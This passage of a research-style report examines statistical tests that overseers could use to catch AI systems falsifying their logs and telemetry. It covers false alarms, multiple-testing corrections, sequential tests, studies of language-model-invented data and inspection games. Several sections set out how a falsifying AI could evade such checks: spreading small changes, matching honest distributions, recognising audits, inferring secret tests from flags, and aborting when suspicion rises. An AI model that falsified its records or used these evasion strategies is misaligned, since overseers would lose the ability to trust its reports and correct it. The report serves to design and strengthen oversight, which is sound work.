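| Duplicate delivery | Whole entries that appear twice | Entry identifiers |

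Rounding can be just as misleading. Suppose a chip's temperature varies around 71.0 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the sensor records whole degrees. About 99% of the readings will be 71, and the recorded standard deviation will be about 0.11. If the overseer expects 0.2 and has 100 independent readings, the chi-square test will give a probability below one in a billion. If the average were 70.5, the readings would split between 70 and 71, and their standard deviation would be 0.5. The same sensor can make honest data look too steady or too noisy, depending on the temperature.

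Tests for regular timing can flag honest data. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) treats evenly spaced connections as a sign that malicious software is reporting to its controller, but a harmless program that checks for updates every 60 seconds would leave the same pattern.

### False alarms in practice

Engineers have measured false alarms in fault and intrusion detectors. These detectors mostly search for unusual events rather than overly regular data, so their error rates don't carry over directly to forensic tests. The error rates do show that a reasonable threshold can perform badly on real machines.

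In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that assumes normal readings follow a bell curve. They set its threshold so that 0.1% of readings in a trial period would exceed it. With a reading every ten seconds, that means about nine flagged readings a day. On six channels from one European Space Agency mission, only 0.2% of the detector's alarms corresponded to real anomalies. On a second mission, all its alarms were correct, but it found only 7% of the anomalies. A false-positive rate measured on one machine may therefore be useless for another.

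Adjusting the threshold to recent data may reduce false alarms. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, retrained their detector every month. It scored about 0.70 out of 1 on both missions, on a measure that combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies detected and gives more weight to correct alarms.

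Results on computer logs can look much better. *NLLog* (2026) reports a detection rate of 96% and a false-positive rate of 0.06% on logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer, and more than 99% of its alarms were right. But anomalies are common in those logs, making up about 10% of the 100-line blocks in Xiao and colleagues' version. If only one block in 1,000 were anomalous, about 62% of the alarms would be right at the same detection and false-positive rates.

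Detectors' scores also depend on how researchers divide the logs. When Xiao and colleagues trained and tested detectors on randomly chosen blocks from this supercomputer's logs, 88% of the test blocks had the same event counts as a training block. The best detectors scored 0.998 on average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal data. When the researchers trained the detectors on earlier logs and tested them on later ones, the best score fell to 0.676. Many kinds of message in the later logs had not existed in the earlier period. An AI overseer would also have to judge future logs, often after software updates.

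*LogNEO* (2026) gives the causes of 50 false alarms on the file-storage logs. Rare but legitimate operations, such as emergency data recovery, caused 62%. The program that sorts messages into types caused another 28% by confusing two types, and randomness in the detector caused the rest. Better sorting can therefore remove many false alarms. In *DeepParse* (2026), it cut them from 147 to 96 a day on one set of company logs and from 211 to 123 on another.

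Security teams also write exceptions for harmless programs. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes how one such program can trigger an alert with every web request, and suggests either an exception or a limit of one alert per computer in a given period. However, *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) warns that exceptions accumulate and persist. If an overseer exempts every heartbeat from a regularity test, the test will also miss a falsified log that imitates one.

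The safest way to find a forensic test's false-positive rate is to run it on trusted logs from the same kind of system. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an overseer needs 299 independent honest logs with no flags, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the overseer needs 2,995 such logs.

### Correcting for many tests

An overseer who runs 20 independent tests on an honest record, each with a threshold of 0.05, has a 64% chance of flagging it at least once. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It works even if the tests are related, but it is strict. To keep the chance of any false flag among 10,000 batches below 5%, the overseer could flag a batch only if its p-value was below 0.000005.

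The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The overseer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα / m

and flags the k batches with the smallest p-values. If the overseer will accept 10% false flags among 10,000 batches, flagging eight requires the eighth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.00008. This would solve the problem in the opening example only if the falsified batches were odd enough to produce such small p-values.

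The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee can fail when tests depend on one another in complicated ways. A newer method uses e-values, which measure evidence against honesty and average at most 1 when the data are honest. An honest record therefore has at most a 1% chance of an e-value of 100 or more. The corresponding rule, called e-BH, finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value satisfies

k × E₍ₖ₎ / m ≥ 1 / α

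and flags the k batches with the largest e-values. In the same example, the eighth-largest would have to be at least 12,500. The guarantee holds however the tests are related.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a correction on AI systems that search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as a tendency to draw orange cats. Without correction, between 40% and 95% of the patterns the systems reported were false. The researchers then used half of each system's queries to find patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs. With the e-BH correction, the false share fell to around the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer true patterns on average. An overseer could similarly look for oddities in half of a set of logs and test for them in the other half.

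E-values also make it easier to combine several tests on one record. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) proves that the average of several e-values is an e-value, even if they are not independent. If three tests chosen in advance give 300, 2 and 1, the average is 101, enough to flag the record at the 1% level. Multiplying them would give 600, but this would exaggerate the evidence if the tests responded to the same quirk in the data.

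### Testing while data keep arriving

Logs keep growing, and an overseer may want to check them every day. Ordinary p-values aren't designed for repeated checks. If the overseer checks an honest record ten times as it grows, with a threshold of 0.05 each time, the chance of at least one false flag is about 19%. If the overseer never stops checking, a false flag eventually becomes almost certain.

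A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score. After t entries, the score is

Mₜ = (probability of the entries if falsified) / (probability of the entries if honest)

Suppose 10% of honest response times end in 7, and the overseer suspects a falsifier whose numbers end in 7 twice as often. The score starts at 1. Each final 7 multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2, and any other final digit multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the log is honest and its digits are independent, these multipliers average exactly 1.

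Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains, then guarantees that an honest log's score has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. A threshold of 1,000 would flag at most one honest log in 1,000, however often the overseer looked and however long the log ran. A log falsified in the suspected way would typically reach that threshold after about 160 entries. If the falsifier overused 3 instead of 7, the score would tend to shrink and the test would probably miss the falsification.

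In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) used this kind of score to predict which AI agents would fail their tasks. A separate program rated each step of an agent's work, and the researchers learned from past runs how those ratings differed between successes and failures. This only estimated the true probabilities, so they couldn't rely on the 1/α threshold. Instead, they recorded the highest score in each of a set of successful runs and chose a threshold that few of those scores exceeded. Across six datasets and three agents, their method controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than the alternatives they tried.

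An overseer could calibrate a falsification test in the same way, but would have far fewer confirmed falsified logs to learn from. A software update that changed what honest logs looked like would also invalidate the calibration. Sequential tests and corrections for multiple tests can't fix a wrong null model. For example, if the null model assumes random intervals, the test will quickly produce an enormous score for an honest heartbeat signal, because heartbeats are sent at regular intervals.

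### From a flag to an inquiry

A false accusation could lead an overseer to shut down a useful AI system or damage an honest developer's reputation. If false alarms were frequent, staff would also learn to ignore the true ones. Still, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that a detector is useless if nobody responds to it, and the downside of responding depends on what the overseer does. If a flag has a 7% chance of being right, an inquiry is worthwhile when catching real tampering would prevent harm worth at least 14 times what the inquiry costs, but 7% is far too low to justify punishment.

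Hartgerink recommends using the better tests only for screening and combining them with other kinds of evidence. If 2% of studies contain fabricated data, a test that detects all of them but also flags 5% of honest studies would be right about only 29% of the studies it flags. Hartgerink's thesis describes this as about one false detection in three, but the correct figure is about seven in ten. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, an earlier version of the same research, argues against applying the tests widely and automatically.

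Hartgerink also advises that whoever follows up a flag should not know what the earlier tests found, because that could bias their judgement. An overseer of AI systems could arrange this by mixing flagged batches with randomly chosen unflagged ones before giving them to an investigator. Checking the unflagged batches would also provide some evidence about what the test had missed. In the opening example, checking the 108 flagged batches and 108 unflagged ones would take about 2% of the work of checking all 10,000, and a reliable check would expose at least 8 of the 10 falsified batches.

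## Do the tests catch data invented by language models?

People invented the numbers in Hartgerink's experiments, but an AI system that falsifies its records will probably use a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model can invent numbers by writing them directly, as it writes words, or by writing and running a program that draws them from a random-number generator. Forensic tests catch many of the numbers that models write directly, but they work less well on numbers from a program, especially if the model has genuine data to imitate.

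### Invented eye patients

In 2023 Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare used OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent data for a clinical trial comparing two kinds of cornea transplant. Wjst examined the data in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* and listed seven flaws. No values were missing, which is rare in a real trial. Some patients' names did not match their sex, too many patients were 17 years old, and some had routine surgery on a weekend.

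Wjst then joined a larger study of the same problem. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, had a later model, GPT-4o, invent 12 datasets for three fictional studies of eye treatments. They ran 304 tests on the datasets and found 103 signs of fabrication (33.9%), including these:

| Flaw | Count |
|---|---|
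| Patients' names did not match their gender | 12 |
| First visits took place at weekends | 12 |
| Study variables had almost no correlation | 12 |
| Ages were wrongly calculated | 9 |
| Last digits followed repetitive patterns | 7 |
| The distribution had a suspicious shape | 6 |
| Values were not evenly spread | 4 |

The errors in names, weekends and ages make up 33 of the 62 signs in the table, and anyone could find them with a calendar. Similar errors in an AI system's log might include an entry from a server that was switched off at the time, or a task recorded as finishing before it started.

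Taloni and colleagues used these results to write instructions for a customised version of GPT-4o, which produced 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) on these datasets found signs of fabrication, and four datasets passed as authentic.

Whether 4.6% is low depends on how often the same tests flag genuine data. If each test had a 5% false-positive rate, 304 tests on genuine datasets would produce about 15 false flags, one more than the improved datasets received. But some of the tests should almost never flag genuine data, because real patients' ages nearly always match their dates of birth. Running the tests on real hospital data would show how strongly the 14 flags suggest fabrication. The improved datasets also had an advantage because they were checked with the same tests that had shaped the instructions. A new test might have caught the four that passed.

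### Numbers that a model writes directly

GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of 200 separate requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tried the same request on five other models.

| Model | Most common answer | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
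| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| A fair random-number generator | Varies | About 3% | About 87 |

GPT-5.4 was much less predictable than the others, but it still answered 73 about 22 times, whereas a fair generator would average two. Newer models are not always better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after GPT-4o and gave the same number every time. Newer models can also have the same favourite numbers as older ones. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later GPT-4o-mini both preferred 47, 57, 42 and 73.

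Much of the bias seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models without this training chose numbers more evenly. Jang and colleagues took two models without this training and added the changes it makes to a model's internal settings, in steps from 0% to 125%. The models' random choices became less accurate at nearly every step. If this training causes the bias, different training could presumably remove it.

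A falsifier usually needs a whole column of numbers, and a model that writes the column in one response can adjust later values to balance earlier ones. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 values from each of 15 standard distributions, such as the bell curve. When each value came from a separate request, ten models failed a statistical test on every distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 values in one response, the typical model passed on one distribution and the best passed on six. For the two models tested at different lengths, the fit got worse as lists grew beyond 1,000 values, so a long invented log may be easier to detect than a short one.

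The order of the values can show that a list was invented even if their frequencies are right. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten lists of 20 outcomes for each of five distributions. The proportions were nearly correct, but the outcomes came in almost the same order in every list, and heads and tails alternated too often in its imitation coin tosses. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a long list from Gemini 2.5 Pro in which the values repeated every ten places. A count of how often each value appeared would show nothing wrong. Autocorrelation at a shift of ten places would reveal the repetition, but at a shift of one place it might not.

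Benford's law may be a poor test for numbers invented by language models. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that digits in a large collection of training text are skewed as the law predicts, and that models' wrong answers to numerical problems are skewed even more towards the common digits. If the numbers that models invent are skewed in the same way, they could pass a first-digit test.

Numbers that a model writes directly need not always be this bad. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a prompting method that has a model calculate random values by arithmetic, without running code. The method's values fitted the target distribution better than those from the alternatives in 24 of 25 comparisons.

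### Too little variation

Models also make invented people too similar. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to describe people whose heights should have had an average of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The models' heights had standard deviations between 0.9 and 5.6 cm. Even at 5.6 cm, a left-tail chi-square test on 40 heights would put the probability of so little variation at about 1 in 80,000.

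More evidence comes from simulated survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of people, with details such as age, income and political party, and asked it to answer opinion questions as each person would. They tried 100 combinations of description and question 50 times each, and in 57 of them the answer never changed. Each description fits many real people, who would disagree with one another, although a single person might be equally consistent.

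*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with real ones from the World Values Survey. The simulated answers had only about 24% of the real variance, so their standard deviation was about half that of the real answers. The shortfall was smaller for a question about homosexuality, a contested subject, where the simulated answers had roughly two-thirds of the real variance.

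An invented dataset can have realistic values in each column but unrealistic combinations of values in its rows. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest set simulated by a language model. All six models they tested missed some combinations of answers that real people gave. In the main comparison, the models did worse than a simple program that chose answers at their real frequencies but ignored any link between questions. An overseer with trusted logs could make a similar comparison. For example, if tasks that use more memory also take longer in those logs, the overseer could check whether the same is true in the suspect data.

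### Values drawn with a program

Using a random-number generator stops a language model from overusing certain numbers. In one of Jang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o stated the probability of each outcome and a program made the draws. About 3% of the draws would have had to change to match the requested distribution, compared with 52% when the model chose the outcomes itself. GPT-4o could state the right probabilities, but its choices did not follow them when it answered one request at a time.

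Gu and colleagues found that when Gemini models wrote and ran a new program for each value, the same values kept coming back, probably because the software that ran the code reset the random seed every time. When told to set the seed from the clock, Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and produced suitably random values, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line. Two supposedly independent logs with the same sequence of "random" values could therefore expose a falsifier, although honest runs with the same seed would match too. A falsifier could avoid the repeated values by generating an entire log in one run.

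Even with a random number generator, a language model still has to specify what the data should look like. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes several mistakes in physics data generated by language models. In a simple circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, but real meters add small errors, so separate measurements never fit the formula exactly. The invented measurements fitted it to the limit of the computer's precision. The noise in the invented data also faded too quickly from one reading to the next, and a change that should have been gradual happened at a sharp threshold.

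Similar checks could work on a chip's telemetry if separate sensors measure its voltage, current and power. But if the chip's software calculates power from the other two readings, genuine values will also fit the formula exactly.

Genuine data can help a model avoid such mistakes. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o invented records of surgical patients that closely resembled a real dataset once researchers had given the model that dataset's averages and other summary statistics. An AI system that can read its own past logs could calculate such statistics from them itself.

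Some of the agents that invented Earth-science and physics results used programs to generate them, and checking whether the number 42 appears too often would probably have missed these inventions.

### Fabricated tables in research papers

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) built a detector specifically for tables invented by language models. They collected 1,012 recent human-written papers on language-processing experiments and had GPT-4o write 976 papers on similar topics, with results tables but no experiments behind them. Three doctoral students who judged 25 real and 25 invented tables had an AUROC of only 0.66, though so few judges give only a rough estimate of how well people do.

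The detector's main idea is that a language model can easily imitate the wording of a results table but has more trouble with the numbers. To measure this, a second language model, the observer, reads the table and estimates the probability of each small piece of text, given what came before. If the n pieces have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, their perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means that the observer was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely options. TAB-AUDIT calculates the perplexity of the table's digits alone, then that of its wording with the numbers hidden. If D is the first minus the second, the mismatch is

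mismatch = sign(D) × ln(1 + |D|)

For example, if the digits have a perplexity of 12 and the wording has a perplexity of 5, D is 7 and the mismatch is ln(8), or 2.08. A high value means the numbers are surprising for a table with such conventional wording. Because both perplexities come from the same table, an unusual topic should affect their difference less than either one alone.

Huang and colleagues also looked for simpler signs:

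| Average per table | Real tables | GPT-4o tables |
|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers equal to the most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |
| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The invented tables are too repetitive and too neatly sorted. They also have fewer arithmetic links between numbers. Real papers often contain these links because researchers report how much one method improves on another. Real tables vary widely on all these measures, so no single measure could identify a fake.

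A classifier that combined all the signs had an AUROC of 0.987 on GPT-4o papers and 0.883 on papers from GPT-5.2, a newer model left out of its training data. It would be much less useful on GPT-5.2 papers than an AUROC of 0.883 suggests. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of real papers, it caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers but only 22% of the GPT-5.2 papers. If one paper in 100 were a GPT-5.2 fabrication, only about 4% of the papers it flagged would be fabricated.

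The mismatch contributed less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. On GPT-4o papers, it had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.79 by itself, depending on the observer. Features of the table's layout, such as the number of rows and columns, reached 0.963 without using the values of the numbers, so the detector may have partly learned how GPT-4o lays out a table. Layout features would not help with most AI logs, because the logging software fixes their layout. More encouragingly, digit patterns and decimal places reached 0.950 by themselves.

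The detector could also have learned to recognise the author instead of the fabrication, because people wrote all the papers with real results and a language model wrote all the papers with invented ones. A fairer test would include papers that a model wrote about experiments it had actually run. This confound matters even more for AI monitoring, where an AI system may write both the honest and the false records.

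Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from a leading language-processing conference, and it flagged 17. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would have flagged about 73 even if every paper was honest, so the rate from the experiment did not carry over to published papers. They had set the threshold using only 51 real papers. Like Hartgerink, they recommend the test only for screening.

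### Logs and telemetry

No published study appears to have tested whether forensic tests can catch agent logs or telemetry invented by a language model. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar test, but its statistical model checks for missing events rather than invented values. It detected 92.3% of the missing events.

The closest evidence about invented values comes from *SciCheck* (2026), which studied the statistics that a researcher submits as proof of having trained an AI model. Each fabricated run began with genuine statistics and continued with those same values plus random noise, as large as the normal variation between training steps. None of the three anomaly detectors tested could separate these runs from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.56 on any type of model. One of the detectors scored 0.98 and 1.00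 on runs with corrupted training data, so it does work on some kinds of tampering. Nothing indicates that a language model wrote the fabricated values, but an agent could easily write a program that uses the same method.

An overseer could run the missing experiment by collecting genuine logs from a range of jobs and instructing several AI agents to invent logs for the same jobs. Some agents would write the values directly, some would use a program, and some would use a program after seeing genuine logs. The overseer would also run the tests on honest logs written by the same agents, to measure the false-positive rate and check that the tests detect more than an AI system's style.

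## Can a falsifier who knows the tests pass them?

A falsifier who knows the tests can, in principle, pass them. If false records have exactly the same statistical distribution as honest ones, they will pass every test of those records as often as honest ones do, including tests nobody has invented yet. Matching the whole distribution is much harder than the task GPT-4o had in producing its improved datasets, because its instructions already took the tests into account. An overseer with enough data can also detect small mistakes in the match.

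### When no test can work

If honest and false records have the same distribution, a test that flags 5% of the honest records will also flag 5% of the false ones, so the overseer could do equally well by flagging records at random. Passing the test would not make a record more likely to be honest. If one record in 1,000 was false before the test, one in 1,000 of the records that passed would be false.

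When the distributions differ, statisticians can measure the gap with the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that the best possible test has a false-positive rate and a miss rate that add up to 1 minus this distance. Every test therefore obeys

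detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

At a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can detect more than 11% of false records.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used this limit to argue that detection becomes unreliable as AI writing gets closer to human writing. At a distance of 0.1, for example, no detector can have an AUROC above about 0.6. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector can do much better with many independent samples from the same source. They calculated that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the number.

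Fewer samples can be enough if the falsifier sometimes writes an impossible entry, because one such entry exposes the record as false. But more data does not always help much. Temperature readings taken a millisecond apart, for instance, mostly repeat the same information. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that extra text cannot make the best detector worse but may never reduce its error to zero.

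A falsifier can pass the tests most easily when the overseer does not know what an honest record should contain. An AI system that really scores 70% on a benchmark could report 80%, with the scatter of a system that really scores 80%. No test of the scores alone could distinguish the false record from that system's honest one. Replaying genuine telemetry takes even less statistical skill.

### How quickly evidence builds up

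If the distributions do differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence each entry provides on average. Let p(x) be the probability of the value x in an honest record and q(x) its probability in a false one. The divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is how many times more likely a value is in an honest record than in a false one, and the formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over honest entries. If the entries are independent, the divergence for n entries is n times the divergence for one.

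According to the Chernoff–Stein lemma, which TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* explains, the best test's miss rate falls roughly as exp(−nD) when the overseer keeps the false-positive rate fixed. Suppose honest readings follow a bell curve, and the falsifier gets the average right but cuts the variance to a quarter. Then D is

½ × (4 − 1 − ln 4) = 0.807

Averaging over false entries instead gives a divergence of 0.318, which determines how fast the false-positive rate falls when the overseer fixes the miss rate. The two values differ because a single reading can be strong evidence that a record is honest but only weak evidence that it is false. A reading three honest standard deviations from the average is about 365,000 times more likely in an honest record than in a false one. A reading exactly at the average is the most suspicious kind, but it is only twice as likely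 in a false record as in an honest one.

A shifted average is much harder to detect. If the falsifier gets the variance right but the average wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation, D is only 0.1²/2 = 0.005 in both directions. The table gives the best test's miss rate for each mistake at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Independent readings | Missed, variance cut to a quarter | Missed, average off by 0.1 standard deviations |
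|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 88% |
| 100 | Practically none | 74% |
| 1,080 | Practically none | 5% |

Ten readings may therefore be enough to catch the first mistake, and 13 readings bring both error rates to 5% or less. The lemma's formula, exp(−nD), estimates the miss rate poorly for records this short because it describes how the rate falls as the number of readings becomes large. For ten readings it gives about 0.03%, but the real miss rate is 11%.

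A sequential test with 5% false-positive and false-negative rates would need about 530 readings on average to check for the shifted average, roughly half as many as a fixed-length test.

These calculations assume that the falsifier doesn't react to earlier entries, but an AI system might read its own log as it writes. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) analyses an opponent that sees every past observation and chooses the distribution of the next one from a fixed set. The probability of a miss still falls exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest divergence between any honest distribution and any distribution the falsifier can use. In the long run, adapting gives the falsifier no advantage over always using the closest imitation. But if the falsifier's options include a distribution that could be honest, as in the benchmark example, the smallest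 divergence is zero and the guarantee disappears.

### How a careful falsifier spreads the changes

Game theorists have studied this kind of contest since the 1960s. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection Games in Arms Control* traces the first such models to talks on banning nuclear tests. After 1968, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shifted attention to whether a plant was secretly removing nuclear material.

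Inspectors check a plant's accounts by adding its net deliveries to its opening stock and subtracting its closing stock. The result should be zero, but measurement errors mean that it rarely is, and an operator can hide a theft among them. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, worked out the best strategies when the operator needs a fixed total amount. The operator should spread the theft over time, taking half in each of two periods if the measurements are equally precise. The inspector should test only the total, because it stays the same however the operator divides the theft. If M is the amount stolen and σ is the standard deviation of the total's error,

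detection rate = Φ(M/σ − z)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve and z is 1.645 for a false-positive rate of 5%.

For example, an operator steals 1 kg a month for a year, and each month's balance has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Twelve separate monthly tests, with a combined false-positive rate of 5%, would detect the theft 47% of the time. A test of the yearly total would detect it 97% of the time. But if the operator took the same 12 kg over four years, a test of the four-year total would detect it only about 53% of the time, because the errors accumulate while the theft stays the same size. (In real accounts, an error in January's closing stock affects January and February in opposite directions and cancels out of the total, which makes the total more reliable than this example suggests.)

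An overseer of AI systems could use the same approach to detect small changes spread across thousands of log entries, but would need to know what the total should be. Conservation of matter provides that figure for a nuclear plant, but few AI logs have an equivalent.

Waiting for the total also delays detection. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore studied a version in which the inspector can raise an alarm early, and the operator can abandon the theft if the first period's figures look too suspicious. An AI system that reads its own logs could back out in the same way. The overseer would then have prevented some of the harm without catching the system.

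A falsifier making large changes may need a different strategy. *Optimal Data Verification Tests* (Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski, 1991) studies an inspector who remeasures some reported values and adds up the differences. This test is the best when the total falsification is small, but calculations suggest that it is not when the total is large. This is probably because a large change spread across every entry would show up in any sample, so the falsifier does better to concentrate it in a few entries that the sample may miss. *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data* (Avenhaus and Leitner, 1983) combines these differences with the material balance, so an operator who falsified the accounts to hide a theft would have to pass both checks at once.

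### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

Random checks let an inspector deter violations without checking everything. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket inspections on public transport as an example. If a fare costs €3 and the fine is €60, dodging the fare no longer pays once inspectors check more than one passenger in 20. Munich's inspection rate was close to the rate this kind of calculation gives, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. An AI system that can recognise an audit has the same advantage.

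The timing of checks matters too. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) considers an inspector who can make only a few inspections over many periods. With one inspection in ten weeks, and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should inspect in the first week with probability 1/11, in the second with probability 1/10 if the inspection has not yet happened, and so on. This makes the inspection twice as likely to fall in the last week as in any other. Without that extra weight, a violator who can see inspections would do better to wait until the inspection was over. The plan does not depend on whether earlier violations went undetected, which the inspector cannot know. An overseer can improve on it by hiding whether a check has taken place.

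A check can deter violations even if it misses most of them. In a model without false alarms, Avenhaus shows that obeying the rules is the better choice when the detection rate exceeds

gain / (gain + penalty)

where the gain is what an undetected violation is worth and the penalty is the cost of being caught. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a detection rate above 10% is enough. If it is only a tenth of the gain, the rate must exceed 91%. Fines could make the penalty large for an AI developer, but it is less clear what would deter an AI system. A system that expected its overseers to replace it anyway would have little to lose by falsifying its records.

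Announcing the inspection plan can also help. If inspections use up resources and the inspectee always obeys, the inspector will be tempted to stop, which would make violations worthwhile again. A credible public commitment to the plan prevents this. In von Stengel's model, the inspectee then obeys as long as any inspections remain. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion for repeated inspections that can produce false alarms. The inspector announces the procedure and the odds but still chooses the dates at random.

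### What the falsifier needs to know

The falsifier first has to learn what honest data look like. A falsifier who estimates an average from 100 independent honest readings will typically be off by a tenth of a standard deviation. An overseer who knew the true average, but not the direction of the falsifier's error, would need about 1,300 invented readings to detect an error of that size with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% chance of missing it. If each record contained 100 independent quantities, each with an error of that size, about 60 records would be enough. Detailed records therefore favour the overseer, provided the overseer has enough trusted data to know the true averages much more precisely than the falsifier does.

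Greater capability would not remove this sampling error, because 100 readings contain limited information, but more data would reduce it. If an AI system had 10,000 past readings, its estimate would typically be off by only a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the overseer would need about 130,000 invented readings to notice. Restricting the system's access to old logs and live sensors could therefore protect the tests better than making them more sophisticated.

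Evidence from AI-written text suggests that models imitate better when they have plenty of examples. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* found that the estimated distance between AI and human writing shrank as language models advanced. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) predicts that it will keep shrinking, because the models are trained to close it. But those models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, whereas nobody trains a general-purpose model mainly to imitate the power readings of one data centre.

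The second difficulty is keeping linked records consistent. A log with 20 numerical fields has 190 pairs of fields that might be related, as well as more complicated relationships that don't show up in any pair. A capable system could handle many of these by simulating the whole machine instead of inventing each column separately. It would still have trouble matching records it could not see. If an independent meter recorded a brief fault in the power supply, even an excellent simulation would miss the fault unless the falsifier knew about it.

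The most realistic way to fake a job's records is to run the job they are supposed to show and keep the measurements. This avoids most statistical mistakes but can be expensive. An operator hiding a large training run behind records of permitted work might need enough hardware to run both, or a suitable recording from an earlier job.

Finally, unless a falsifier has completely solved the first two problems and so matched the honest distribution, it has to guess which differences the overseer will look for. A capable system could guess better by working through the published tests and inventing others.

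### Should overseers keep their tests secret?

Keeping the tests secret helps only while the falsifier imitates honest data imperfectly. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Tulsiani also proves, the best test compares the record's probability under the honest distribution with its probability under the false one. An overseer rarely knows the false distribution, so they must partly guess which tests to use. A falsifier who knows which tests were chosen needs to correct only the features those tests measure.

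If an overseer has 50 tests and a false record would fail five of them, choosing ten tests at random would expose the record 69% of the time. Always using the same ten would not expose it at all if the falsifier had prepared for them. But statistical tests, unlike visits to a nuclear plant, take little effort to run, so the overseer could run all 50, with a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms. Secrecy is therefore most valuable for tests that the falsifier has not anticipated.

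Most of the useful tests are public, and a language model's training data may describe them. An AI system that helps maintain the monitoring software might be able to read the others. Secret tests also leak through their results, because a system that learns which of its records were flagged can start to work out why. An overseer may not notice that a secret test has leaked and could keep relying on it.

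Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Klaassen had published the measure used against Förster, and Matuschek could not have shown that it was biased otherwise. A developer accused on the basis of a secret test could not check whether the test's null model suited the data, and outside experts could not measure its false-positive rate.

Cryptographers have long preferred systems that remain secure even if everything except the key is public. Overseers could likewise publish their methods, thresholds and false-positive rates, but keep secret which records they will examine closely and when. They could also keep a few tests secret to estimate how many false records the published tests miss. If one of these secret tests flagged a record, overseers could look for other evidence before accusing anyone, then act on what they found without revealing the test.

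## What can overseers check when the numbers look plausible?

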